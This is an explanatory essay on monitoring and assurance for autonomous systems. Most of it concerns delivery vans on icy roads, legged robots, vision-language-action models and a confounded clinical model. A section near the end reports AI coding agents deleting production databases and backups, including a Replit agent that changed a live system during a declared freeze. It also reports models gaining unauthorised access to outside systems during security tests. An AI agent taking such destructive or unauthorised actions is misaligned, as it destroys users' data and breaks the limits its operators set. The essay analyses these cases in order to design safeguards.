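A monitor can use stored commands to detect conditions that current inputs do not show. Two vans may have identical views of a clear junction, although an officer ordered one of them to stop 20 seconds ago. A monitor can tell them apart if it has a record of the order, but not from current images alone. Such a record might have prevented the Waymo collision that happened after cross-traffic hid an officer.

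Many cars already do this with speed limits, which they keep displaying after passing the sign. For an officer's order, the record should contain the junction the order covers, the time and the events that cancel it. Before the van moves, a monitor compares the van's planned path with every order in force and blocks any path that would break one. The check needs only the path and the record, so it could work even if the planner is a single neural network with no readable memory.

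The record can fail too. If a software restart erases it, the van may drive off despite the officer's signal. The software might also mistake a pedestrian's wave for an order, leaving the van waiting for a cancellation that never comes. A time limit helps if the van requests confirmation from remote staff when the time runs out. A 30-second limit would trigger requests during many genuine traffic stops, but a five-minute limit could leave the van blocking a junction for five minutes after a mistake.

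### Thresholds and the danger of stopping

Every monitor needs a threshold, and a lower one gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. Suppose the van checks its deceleration ten times a second and the measurement errors follow a normal distribution. If a single reading two standard deviations too low sets off the alarm, false alarms will occur about every 4 seconds of braking. Requiring three such readings in a row reduces that to about one every 2.4 hours of braking but delays the alarm by another 0.2 s. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but on a long hill that is missing from the map, every reading could be wrong in the same direction.

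A high rate of false alarms may be acceptable if the response to an alarm is mild. Subramanian and Büker describe a monitor that warns when a laser scanner's data are too poor to establish a vehicle's position. In simulation, the monitor was right every time it classified the vehicle as inside its operational design domain (ODD), but only 23.54% of the time when it classified the vehicle as outside.

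Suppose the van stops in its lane after each such warning, and 0.5% of these stops lead to a rear-end collision. Suppose also that driving on leads to a crash 1% of the time after a correct warning and is safe after a false one. The average risk of driving on would then be 0.24%, so stopping would be about twice as dangerous. Slowing down gradually might be safer than either.

Stopping in a live lane is especially dangerous on ice, because the low grip that sets off the van's alarm would also make it harder for the driver behind to avoid the van. A driver approaching at 100 km/h with a reaction time of 2 seconds needs about 112 m to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.7, but 252 m if it is 0.2. Aslam and colleagues note that a vehicle at motorway speed may have no safe state it can reach immediately, so it has to keep operating until it reaches one. The van could slow gradually with its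 hazard lights on and leave the road at the next lay-by.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes software that predicts whether a walking robot can stop safely. The monitor performed well despite changes in the robot's joints but was sensitive to changes in ground friction. On a floor with very high grip, a sudden stop can tip the robot over its feet. High friction can therefore make a stop dangerous and also make the monitor's prediction less reliable.

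A system can use a low threshold for a mild response and a higher one for a drastic response. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that switches a robot from walking to balancing when it predicts a fall or its prediction is too uncertain. The monitor gave no false alarms during undisturbed walking or gentle pushes. It also gives a stronger signal when it has high confidence that the robot will fall. Under the hardest pushes, this signal came on average 0.58 s before the robot's torso hit the ground, which might leave time to reduce the harm. The van could similarly slow down on weak evidence of ice and leave the road only on strong evidence.

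The van also needs a rule for setting off again. *Physical AI* points out that reaching a safe state does not show that a system can continue its task. A van that has pulled over because of ice should wait for new information about the road, such as a salting record, because its camera image may look the same as before.

### Watching the whole fleet

A fleet can detect changes too rare for one van to detect. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses *safety performance indicators* (SPIs) for this purpose. An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, chosen so that crossing it casts doubt on a particular claim in the assurance case. If the team claims that its vans rarely drive onto ice at normal speed, it could count the slips that the motion check records on wet-looking roads.

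Suppose 100 vans each cross ten wet-looking roads a day, and one icy crossing in five involves enough braking for the motion check to detect the ice. Over five days, the fleet should record an average of 0.5 slips in the mild month and 5 in the cold one. If the threshold is three slips in five days, the team has an 88% chance of noticing the change within the first five days of the cold month. In mild conditions, the same threshold would produce a false alarm in 1.4% of five-day periods, or about once a year. A single van would need 500 days to collect as much evidence.

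The vans have to drive on ice to collect this evidence. In those five days they would cross about 25 icy roads, most of them without a recorded slip. A near miss, such as a slip that ends safely, can reveal the danger before anyone is hurt. But the number of recorded slips also depends on how the vans drive. If a software update makes them brake more gently, recorded slips will fall even if there is just as much ice. The team should therefore also record how many crossings involved enough braking to reveal low grip.

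Recording where near misses happen can make them more useful. Subramanian and Büker describe a 2017 safety module that records where a vehicle breaks a safety rule, such as keeping a minimum distance from other vehicles. When enough breaches accumulate in one area, the vehicle changes its behaviour there, for example by driving more slowly. Slower driving should reduce the breaches, but if the software treated that reduction as proof that the area had become safe, it would raise the speed and recreate the danger.

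People outside the company can report events that the vans do not record. A resident may see a van slide gently through a junction, or a road crew may know that a drain has begun to leak across a bridge. They need a contact who answers quickly, and San Francisco's dispatchers did not always have one during the power cut. The company should match each report to its own records by time and place. A reported slide with no matching record is evidence that the motion check missed it.

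The overlap between the two sources also gives an estimate of how many events both missed. Suppose the vans record 40 slips in a winter, outsiders report 20, and 10 appear in both sets. The vans recorded half of the slips that outsiders reported. If they also recorded half of all slips, the total was 80. The two sources together found 50, so both missed about 30. This assumes the sources record slips independently. If both are more likely to record dramatic slips than gentle ones, the true number of missed slips is probably higher.

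## Stating the gaps in the assurance case

If the van's team estimates that about 30 slips went unrecorded last winter, the assurance case should include that estimate. Readers cannot tell what a case covers if it leaves out such doubts, though it may look stronger without them. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, note that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, so it should state what it does and does not guarantee.

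### An argument for a slippery road

Suppose the van reliably detects a stopped vehicle 50 m ahead and takes 0.5 s to start braking. It cannot measure the grip ahead, so the team limits its speed based on the road surface temperature that a weather service reports. The van drives at up to 50 km/h where the surface is above 3°C, and at up to 30 km/h elsewhere.

| Part of the argument | What the team writes |
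|---|---|
| Claim | The van can stop before it hits a stationary vehicle in its lane. |
| Setting | Three delivery routes on level roads in one town |
| Known gap | No input measures grip ahead of the wheels. Surface temperature does not reveal oil, mud or wet leaves. |
| Assumption about grip | μ is at least 0.25 where the reported surface temperature is above 3°C, and at least 0.1 elsewhere. |
| Evidence | Braking tests at both levels of grip, detection tests at 50 m, and 3,000 friction measurements on roads above 3°C, none below 0.25 |
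| Monitor | The van checks the reported temperature before each stretch of road, and records any braking that falls short of the command. |
| Person who must act | The depot's duty controller limits every van to 30 km/h within five minutes of a shortfall on a road reported as warm. |

If the assumption is true, the van needs 46 m to stop from 50 km/h and 40 m from 30 km/h, including the distance it covers before braking. Both distances are less than 50 m, so the claim follows. If the van drives at 50 km/h and μ is 0.1, it needs 105 m to stop.

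The team should also write down how the assumption could be wrong. Some ice has a μ of 0.05. On that ice, the van would need 75 m to stop from 30 km/h, and it would have to slow to 24 km/h to stop within 50 m.

The friction measurements also leave some doubt, because 3,000 good results are consistent with low grip on as many as one warm road in 1,000. Low grip causes a collision only if something is in the way. If one stretch of road in 10,000 has a stopped vehicle on it, multiplying the two figures gives a risk of one in 10 million. The true risk is probably higher, because ice makes other drivers crash or get stuck, so stopped vehicles are more common on slippery roads.

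A camera that labels roads as icy could not support the claim by itself. Adler and Klaes note that common machine-learning classifiers misclassify between one in ten and one in 1,000 inputs. The strictest level of functional safety allows a safety function to fail at most once in 10,000 demands.

### Black ice, worn tyres and old weather data

A reviewer can test the argument by looking for *defeaters*, the assurance term for facts that would break it. Three plausible defeaters for the van affect different parts of the argument.

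Suppose the weather service reports 4°C for a stretch of road, but a shaded bridge on it is at −1°C and has black ice. The braking tests are still valid, but the assumption is false because it treats the reported temperature as the bridge's temperature. The error is 5°C, and the margin allows for only 3°C. The monitor uses the same report, and its braking check comes too late to help.

The team could compare the reports with readings from thermometers on each bridge on clear nights. Until it has the results, it can change the setting so that the van crosses every bridge at 30 km/h or less from November to March. Narrowing the setting is often the quickest fix, and Waymo did this as an interim remedy for flooding.

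The argument fails if the van's tyres are worn, even with perfect weather data, because grip depends on the tyre as well as the road, and the friction meter used its own tyre. If worn tyres reduce the van's grip by 30%, it needs 63 m to stop from 50 km/h and 55 m from 30 km/h. The claim then fails on both warm and cold roads. The setting needs a minimum tread depth, and the evidence must include braking tests with tyres worn to that depth. The software should prevent a route from starting without a recent tread measurement, and the mechanic must have the authority to keep a van in the depot.

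A stale weather feed does not affect the road measurements or braking tests, but it can prevent the monitor from detecting a frozen road. If the feed stops updating at 4 p.m., when the road is at 5°C, the van could still be using that value at 10 p.m., when the road is at −2°C, because the monitor checks the value but not its age. If roads on these routes cool by at most 2°C an hour, a road at 3°C takes at least 90 minutes to reach freezing. The team could therefore treat any value more than 30 minutes old as missing, which leaves some margin for errors in the weather report. The van should then slow to 30 km/h without waiting for the duty controller. The team must count the age from the time of measurement, because a server can send an old value in a new message.

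The weather service can support this part of the argument with its own assurance case. Adler and Klaes describe modular cases, in which one component's case guarantees what another's demands. The van's case would demand a measurement time with every temperature. A demand that no component can meet becomes a restriction on how people may use the system.

### What the guidance requires

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes SACE, the University of York's method. SACE requires an argument that the system is safe within its defined operating context, and another that it remains sufficiently safe outside it. A company that excludes icy roads from the ODD must therefore still explain what happens when the vehicle meets ice. The guidance also gives the example of a flash flood that puts a car outside its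 limits before the car can avoid the water.

Under SACE, developers must show that their description of the operating context includes every feature that could affect safety, in enough detail. For an office robot, the description should say whether a door is translucent, because lidar may fail to detect one that is. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* warns that describing an open environment completely could be intractable, and recommends a targeted description. The van's team should therefore focus on details that change the safe speed, such as which bridges are in shade.

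Developers must also document how the system recognises the edge of its operating context, including any indirect measurements. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car with a rainfall limit, which treats its automatic wipers switching to their rapid setting as a sign that it has reached the limit. This is acceptable because the wipers switch at a lower rainfall. The van's 3°C threshold similarly gives early warning of ice, but no temperature threshold can give early warning of oil.

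Readings close to a threshold can make a system switch back and forth. Hawkins and colleagues suggest it may be better to treat the system as outside its limits for a minimum period. The van could slow down at 3°C and stay slow for at least half an hour.

If the assurance case relies on handing control to a person, it needs separate evidence for that step. The guidance reports that a driver can take around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. At 50 km/h the van would travel 486 m in that time, so a remote driver could not take over soon enough to help it at the bridge. For this reason, the duty controller's task in the argument is to slow the rest of the fleet.

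SACE covers work done before deployment and assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe". Conditions can change after deployment, so the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* advises developers to write down their assumptions about the environment and says these may need monitoring throughout the system's life.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, also requires a structured argument, supported by evidence, that covers what happens when a vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD). The standard does not set a maximum crash rate. One of the van's safety performance indicators could be how often it brakes less effectively than expected on roads reported as warm. Such cases would be evidence against the assumption about grip.

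Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2021, gives more attention to doubts. Reviewers check that the evidence logically supports the claim, search for defeaters, and weigh the doubts that remain. The aim is *indefeasible* confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. The van's argument did not meet that standard before the team dealt with the shaded bridge. The team should keep that objection and its answer in the case so that a later reviewer can check whether the answer still holds.

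### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A good assurance case helps little if the person who approves the van does not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a well-written case is no longer enough to show this understanding, partly because AI can now produce coherent documents that nobody has thought through. They want decision-makers to show that they understand the safety argument, the decision, why it was framed that way, and the *system-in-context*, meaning the system and its operating environment.

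For the van, that environment includes the weather service, the salting crews, the mechanic and the duty controller. Barrett and colleagues warn that narrowing the system's boundary can by itself make a case coherent. If the team declares the weather feed the supplier's responsibility, the case no longer covers the stale feed, but the van can still drive onto the ice.

They also ask reviewers to look for simplifications that are false but "true enough" for the decision. A single grip value for a whole road may be true enough if it is the lowest value on that road, but not if it is an average.

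Decision-makers then record what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. A manager may not need to know how the weather service's model works, but does need to know how far off its temperatures can be on a bridge.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent to write its robots' software. Over 12 weeks, four people played the roles of domain experts and decision-makers. Serious objections led them to add controls and to widen the system to include the whole software development process. They also changed the decision from deploying the agent to investing in more controls and evidence. They designed tests of the decision-makers' understanding but did not run them, so the trial shows that the method can change a decision but not that it can identify a decision-maker who has misunderstood the case.

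### What the law requires

Some laws require an automated vehicle to detect the limits of its ODD as well as stay within them. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The system must prompt the driver to take over when it reaches its limits, and must adapt its speed to conditions such as bad weather. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires fully automated vehicles to recognise the boundaries of their ODD and respond when conditions fall outside it. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

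California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. Their safety-case, reporting and enforcement requirements apply to all manufacturers, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the safety case must cover hardware, software and operational readiness. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

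California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and operating weather when public safety requires it, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If a van has trouble on ice, for example, the department could limit its speed in freezing weather and let it keep working on warm days.

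Companies must also complete at least 50,000 test miles with light vehicles, or 500,000 with heavy ones, before moving to the next phase. A company seeking to deploy vehicles can count some miles from other places only if the ODD there was comparable to California's, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. This rule is sensible, but a company could still drive 50,000 miles within California without encountering ice, so the safety case has to include the missing evidence.

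A duty to detect the edge of an ODD is only as useful as the company's definition of that edge. If the van's ODD excludes falling snow, its cameras may detect every snowfall, but the van can still comply while driving over black ice under a clear sky. A limit on road grip would match the danger, but the van could not detect when grip fell below it.

### Average crash rates and recurring hazards

Even a complete assurance argument does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Waymo compares its overall injury record with that of human drivers, according to The Straits Times, while California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways over a recurring hazard that had caused no reported injuries.

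The best argument for judging by average crash rates is that they cover every kind of crash, even kinds nobody thought to list. Comparing these rates also accounts for how people would travel without the service. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has one injury crash per million miles, and the human drivers who would replace it have four. A ban that moves 10 million miles to those drivers would lead to 30 more injury crashes. Waymo's position has some independent support. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as its fleet grew.

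But an average can hide a serious hazard that arises on a small share of trips. It also leaves out near misses. CBS News reported that in May a Waymo car carrying a couple drove through a construction zone and sped up, and police chased it. One passenger recalled thinking that they were going to die. If nobody was hurt, that trip counts towards the injury rate in the same way as an uneventful one. The average also does not show who bears the risk, which can fall on road workers who, unlike the passengers, did not choose to take it.

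The best argument for judging each hazard separately is that a regulator should not have to wait for a death when the danger is already clear. The 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused no reported injuries, but that record is consistent with a chance of injury as high as 24% per incident. The incidents also recurred after Waymo's repairs. In an assurance case, that would defeat the claim that Waymo had fixed the fault, even if its average crash rate were low.

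Judging by hazard ignores evidence too. A count of incidents leaves out how many miles the cars drove, how often human drivers enter closed lanes over the same distance, and the injuries that might occur if passengers switch to more dangerous ways of travelling. Regulators may also act more readily on hazards that attract police and reporters than on less visible ones that hurt more people.

On the public evidence, California had the stronger case in November. The hazard had recurred after a repair, and the restriction let Waymo continue on surface streets, so the public kept much of whatever safety benefit the service provides. Tests of the repaired software and a comparison of how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed freeway lanes per mile would be more persuasive than an overall average. Waymo could collect some of this evidence from its freeway tests with safety drivers.

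### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can find a gap in the van's assurance case without being an expert on tyres or neural networks. The answers below sound reassuring but leave the question open.

| Question | Inadequate answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangerous conditions can the van not detect? | "Its sensors cover the full 360 degrees." | Whether any sensor responds to grip |
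| How does the van detect that it has left its ODD? | "Icy roads are outside the ODD." | An input that detects ice early enough |
| What would show that the assumption about grip is false? | "We have found no exceptions." | A result that would count against it, and a plan to look for one |
| What happens if the weather feed stops? | "The supplier is very reliable." | The maximum age of the data, and what the van does after that |
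| Which tyres and software produced the test results? | "The van passed all its tests." | Whether the results apply to the vans now on the road |
| Who acts on an alarm, and how quickly? | "Our operations team monitors the fleet at all times." | A named role, a deadline and the authority to slow or stop the vans |
| What did the team leave out of the case? | "Road maintenance is the council's responsibility." | How the van stays safe if the council does not salt a bridge |
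| How do you know that the repair worked? | "Our vans crash less often than human drivers." | Tests of the repaired fault, and its rate of recurrence |

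## Applying the method to robots, clinical models and software agents

A reviewer can ask much the same questions about systems that don't use roads. Which dangerous condition is missing from the inputs, who knows about it, and what could supply that information? For a robot crossing a factory floor, the missing condition may again be grip. For a model that predicts which patients will die, it may be the treatment they received. For a software agent, which carries out computer tasks by itself, it may be whether a database is a test copy or the real one.

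### How a walking robot detects a slippery floor

*RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) showed that a legged robot can adjust to a slippery floor using only the recent history of its own movements. The 12 kg, four-legged robot had no camera, and its sensors measured joint position and speed, body tilt and which feet were touching the ground. None of them measured friction, but the same command produces different movements on different floors. When a leg pushes backwards on concrete, it meets resistance and lags behind its command, whereas on oil the foot slides and the joint moves more freely.

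Kumar and colleagues trained the software in simulation in two stages. In the first, the simulator supplied the true friction, load, motor strength and terrain height as 17 numbers. One network compressed these into eight, which the controller used as it learned to walk. In the second stage, another network learned to reproduce the eight numbers from the robot's last 50 states and commands, which cover half a second. The real robot uses this second network because it has no access to the true values. To make sure the training data included stumbles, Kumar and colleagues let the untrained second network control the simulated robot.

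Simulated tests compared several controllers on walks where friction, load and other conditions kept changing. A controller trained to walk without any estimate of these conditions succeeded in 62.4% of walks. One that inferred them from its movements succeeded in 73.5%, and one that received the true values succeeded in 76.2%. A perfect friction sensor under the feet would therefore have added at most 2.7 percentage points to the second controller's success rate. The comparison doesn't show how much advance information would help, because even the true values described only the ground where the robot already was.

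Kumar and colleagues tested the real robot by covering its feet in plastic and having it cross an oiled plastic sheet. It succeeded in 90% of runs. In one run, the robot began to slip after about 2 seconds, the network's estimate changed, and the robot recovered its normal rhythm. The estimate stayed at its new level while the floor was still slippery. The method also handled weight, another property that a camera may not show. Training loads went up to 6 kg, but the real robot carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate.

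An engineer cannot read a friction coefficient from the eight numbers. Kumar and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because different combinations of conditions can affect the robot's movement in the same way, and the controller only needs to choose the right action. When they had a network predict the physical values directly, the robot's success rate was only 56.5%. A runtime monitor that checks friction against a limit would still need a separate estimate of friction.

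The method works partly because the robot is slow. Training rewarded speeds up to 0.35 m/s, at which the robot covers 18 cm in half a second. The van covers 6.9 m in that time at 50 km/h. A four-legged robot can also often recover when one foot slips. But it has to step on the oil before it can respond, and with some hazards it cannot recover after the first step. Kumar and colleagues report failures after sudden falls on stairs and when rocks blocked several legs, and they conclude that a truly reliable robot also needs vision.

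### From one footstep to the ground ahead

More recent work tries to connect a robot's contact with the ground to what it can see or has already mapped. *CART* (2026) addresses ground whose appearance is misleading, such as snow over grass. Its software learns whether the robot's contact with the ground agrees with the visual cues, then adjusts the robot's movement commands to reduce slipping. It can run on Spot, a commercial four-legged robot, without access to the low-level controller that moves the legs. If the snow is firmer or softer than it looked, the robot can correct for this only after its first step.

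Slipping also causes a robot to lose track of its position. Many legged robots calculate how far they have moved by assuming that a foot on the ground stays still. As *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (2026) explains, movements that violate this assumption can reveal a loss of traction. Without correction, a foot that slides back 2 cm at every step would put the robot's position estimate 2 m off after 100 steps, and the robot might then walk into a hazard it had correctly mapped.

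*TRACE* (2026) tested a learned method for estimating position from body sensors alone. A robot walked 32.3 m in a minute on a white board covered with boric acid powder, which lowered the friction coefficient to below 0.3. The method's position error was 44.1% lower than that of the best other method tested on that surface. On an air mattress, a kind of soft ground not included in the training simulations, it was 53.8% lower. These are good results on surfaces that break the usual assumption, but they measure how well the robot tracks its position, not how well it estimates grip.

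A robot can also test the ground on purpose. *Proprioceptive Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments* (2026) describes a legged robot that measures how strongly loose ground resists each foot as it sinks in. A model of walking uses this resistance to predict slip, and the software maps the predicted slip and its uncertainty at each location. It treats areas of high slip as high-risk because the robot could get stuck there. The map is inferred between footsteps, just as a car's grip map is inferred between hard stops. The researchers validated the walking model on dry, loose material and note that other ground may require new parameters.

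### Heat and radiation

Some robots now use a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. With only an ordinary camera, the model may not be able to tell a hot pan from a cold one. *Safe-Night VLA* (2026) adds a thermal camera for robots that handle objects. Its benchmark includes objects that look alike but differ in temperature, targets hidden beneath a surface, and scenes where an ordinary camera's images are misleading.

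Adding a sensor to a trained model usually requires new data and retraining. Son and Zhang (2026) avoid this in *Seeing the Invisible* by using the model's existing ability to steer around visible obstacles. When a sensor detects a nearby source of heat or radiation, their software calculates which way the robot should go and draws a virtual obstacle in the camera image. The obstacle moves from frame to frame, and the robot goes around it. The software draws the same obstacle for both hazards, so engineers can add another sensor without retraining the model.

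In tests on a real robot, Son and Zhang measured the safety of each path and averaged the worst 10%. This average improved by 63.45% near heat sources and 32.59% near radiation sources. The worst paths matter because a robot that usually stays far from a source may still pass dangerously close once. But a relative improvement does not show whether the result was safe enough. For example, a score improves by 63% whether it rises from 0.30 to 0.49 or from 0.60 to 0.98.

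The size and position of the virtual obstacle also matter. A robot can safely pass a few centimetres from a chair, but not from a strong radiation source. For a small source, halving the distance roughly quadruples the dose rate. If the model treats the virtual obstacle like a chair, the software has to draw it large enough to keep the robot at a safe distance from the source, without hiding a person standing behind it.

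Gas would be harder to represent this way, and Son and Zhang's results do not cover it. Gas can drift, fill a room or collect near the floor, so there may be no clear path around it. A robot with a gas detector might do better to leave the area. The planner would have to make that decision, because a picture of an obstacle cannot express it.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) tests these models on a wider range of dangers, with 13 categories that include excessive force, getting too close to heat, contradictory instructions and blocked views. The researchers add hazards to ordinary tasks without changing the robot's goal. To interpret a failure, a developer would need to know what information the robot had. If a robot with only a colour camera touches a hot plate that looks cold, the failure shows a sensing gap. If the plate glows red or the robot has been told that it is hot, better software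 could have prevented the contact.

### The treatment missing from the patient records

A model can also be unsafe because its data leave out something people did. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the models learned a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

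The pattern was real because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of pneumonia patients in general. The model's inputs included asthma but not the treatment that followed. If a hospital had used its predictions to decide whom to send home, it might have withheld from patients with asthma the care that had kept their predicted risk low.

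Some invented numbers show why more records would not have helped. Suppose that 95% of asthma patients receive intensive care and 5% of those die, while the death rate would be 20% without it. The records then show a death rate of:

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%

With 10,000 such patients, the standard error of this figure is about 0.23 percentage points, and with a million it is about 0.02. More patients narrow the estimate around 5.75%, but the hospital needs the 20% figure to decide whether to treat these patients at home.

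Testing on more records of the same kind would not reveal the error either. Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, and kept 4,352 of the records for testing. Asthma patients in the test group had received the same special care, so a model that rated them as low risk would score well. Correcting the asthma rule could make the model safer but lower its test score.

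The hospital staff knew who had gone to intensive care, so this was a context gap. Adding the treatment to the data would help but would not be enough, because the few asthma patients who stayed out of intensive care were probably the mildest cases. Their death rate might be 8%, not 20%. The model would also need a good measure of how ill each patient was when the doctor decided. If every asthma patient had gone to intensive care, no record could show what happens without it. A randomised trial could, but Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical.

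Medical knowledge can fill part of the gap. Caruana and colleagues built a model whose prediction is a sum of separate terms. Most terms use a single input, and a doctor can inspect each one as a graph. The model learned the asthma pattern again. A doctor could remove that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. If the term were removed, asthma would have no effect on the prediction, so the predicted risk would still be too low if asthma patients are in more danger. Doctors know which way to correct the graph, but they may have to estimate by how much.

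The earlier team had rejected its most accurate models, which were neural networks, because nobody could tell what other dangerous patterns they had learned. The team could have tested any model by changing only the asthma entry in a patient's record and comparing the two predictions, but such a test finds only the problems that someone thinks to look for. The graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, which the earlier team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

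The missing measurements also reflected the doctors' judgement. In 91% of the records, heart rate was coded as zero, meaning that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No record had a value between 40 and 120 beats per minute. If a hospital later connected the model to a monitor that sent every patient's real heart rate, most patients would have values in a range missing from the model's training data.

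Caruana and colleagues also studied readmission to hospital within 30 days, using about 20 times as many training patients and 86 times as many inputs. The larger dataset still contained effects of treatment. Patients with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year had a lower risk of readmission, because many were receiving regular dialysis. The outcome was also misleading for some very old patients, because those who died at home counted as not readmitted. A hospital that took a low predicted risk as a sign of good health would be wrong about such patients.

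Whether a model like this is safe depends on the decision it informs. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired pneumonia model as right for health insurers but says it needs repair before it is used to choose treatment. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care patients usually receive, and the model's predictions are accurate under that care. If a doctor uses a prediction to treat a patient differently, it may no longer be accurate.

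### A live database that looked disposable

Software agents can lack a fact that is obvious to the people around them, such as whether customers are using a system. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online teaching community DataTalks.Club, describes such a case in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to set up a second website. The agent managed his cloud systems through Terraform, which compares a description of the systems a user wants with a stored record of the ones that exist.

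Grigorev had changed laptops, and the record was still on the old one. With an empty record, Terraform began creating about a hundred new systems when he expected five or six. He stopped the agent and told it to delete only the new systems, leave the live service alone, and show him a list first. Meanwhile, he copied an archive of the missing record from the old laptop. The agent unpacked it into its working folder, so the record now described the live service. The agent then suggested removing everything with a single command. Grigorev agreed, and the command deleted the live service's database, which held years of course data, as Fortune (2026) reports.

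This was mainly a context gap, and the missing fact was that the record had changed. Grigorev had made the archive and the agent had unpacked it, so either could have found out. Grigorev did not notice, and nothing in his account suggests that the agent checked. The order to leave production alone could not protect the database unless the agent could tell which systems were production.

Even without knowing what was live, the agent could have followed the instruction to show a list first. A list made just before the final command would have included the production database, but Grigorev does not mention one. Since he had approved the command, it is unclear whether the agent disregarded his earlier instruction or treated the approval as replacing it.

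Human approval did not help because Grigorev was missing the same fact as the agent. On the comments page of his newsletter, alexeyondata, a reader asked whether the loss would still have happened with an automatic check before sensitive operations. Grigorev appears to have replied that it most likely would, because he saw the command and was fine with it. A request for approval is more useful if it includes the missing fact. Asking "Delete the database that your live website is using?" instead of "Delete everything in this folder's record?" would probably have warned him.

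The hundred planned systems were an early sign of trouble. A simple monitor could compare the number of systems an agent is about to create or delete with the number the user expects, and stop the agent if they differ greatly. The check on a van's braking similarly compares expected with actual braking, but this monitor could run before anything changes.

The deletion also removed the backups that Grigorev had counted on. Amazon's cloud service had kept a hidden copy and took 24 hours to make it available. He has since turned on protection against deletion, moved the new website into a separate Terraform project and set up a nightly backup that does not depend on the database. He blames his own process rather than the agent, and argues that an agent should have no access to a live database. But he decided that fully separate accounts were too much work for a one-person project.

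### Missing facts and disregarded instructions

A better record of which systems were live would not help an agent that ignores it. Fortune (2025) reported in July that an agent from the software company Replit had changed a live system during a declared freeze on changes. According to Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing it, the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. If the agent's instructions included the freeze when it acted, it already had the information, so this was a response failure and the repair would be a lock that prevents changes during a freeze.

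A case from April 2026 seems to combine both problems. An agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, was trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials in a test environment. In 9 seconds, it deleted a storage volume that held live data and the backups, according to the founder's post in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026). The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. It was missing a fact that it could have looked up or asked about.

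The agent also wrote that it had broken a rule against destructive actions. But the rule it quoted mentions only destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a Git command. The instructions may also have had a gap. An agent's explanation is weak evidence because a language model can produce a plausible account of a mistake that doesn't identify the cause. Logs of what the agent read before it acted would be better evidence.

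According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the cloud provider's software did not require confirmation, and the agent's access token permitted far more than it was meant to. A token limited to the test environment would have protected the data whether the agent lacked information or ignored a rule.

Software agents can also receive false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. After an earlier search had missed one case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar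 or greater severity.

Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to a "false belief about whether the environment was real", according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*. But one of the models stopped once it recognised that it had reached a live system, so in that case, at least, the inputs contained enough evidence to contradict the instructions. The other models may have had weaker evidence or failed to recognise it. Anthropic was assessing its own models, so an outside review of the transcripts would make its explanation more convincing.

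Developers can separate these causes with a paired test in an isolated copy of the system. They give the agent the same task twice, stating clearly in only one run that the system is live. If the agent deletes data in both runs, supplying the fact is not enough. If it stops only when it has the statement, developers need to make sure it always gets one. A third run that falsely describes the system as a simulation would show whether the agent notices evidence to the contrary.

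### Slowing down, asking and noticing a mistake

Road vehicles, legged robots, clinical models and software agents have different ways of coping when a fact is missing.

| System | Effect of slowing down | Who can answer a question | Feedback from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicle | Shortens the stopping distance | Remote staff, if they reply in time | Slip, once the wheels are on the ice |
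| Legged robot | Gives more time to recover | An operator, though a test step may be quicker | Slip at almost every step on a slippery floor |
| Clinical model | None by itself, though staff can observe a patient for longer | The doctor treating the patient | None, unless the hospital records the outcome and sends it back |
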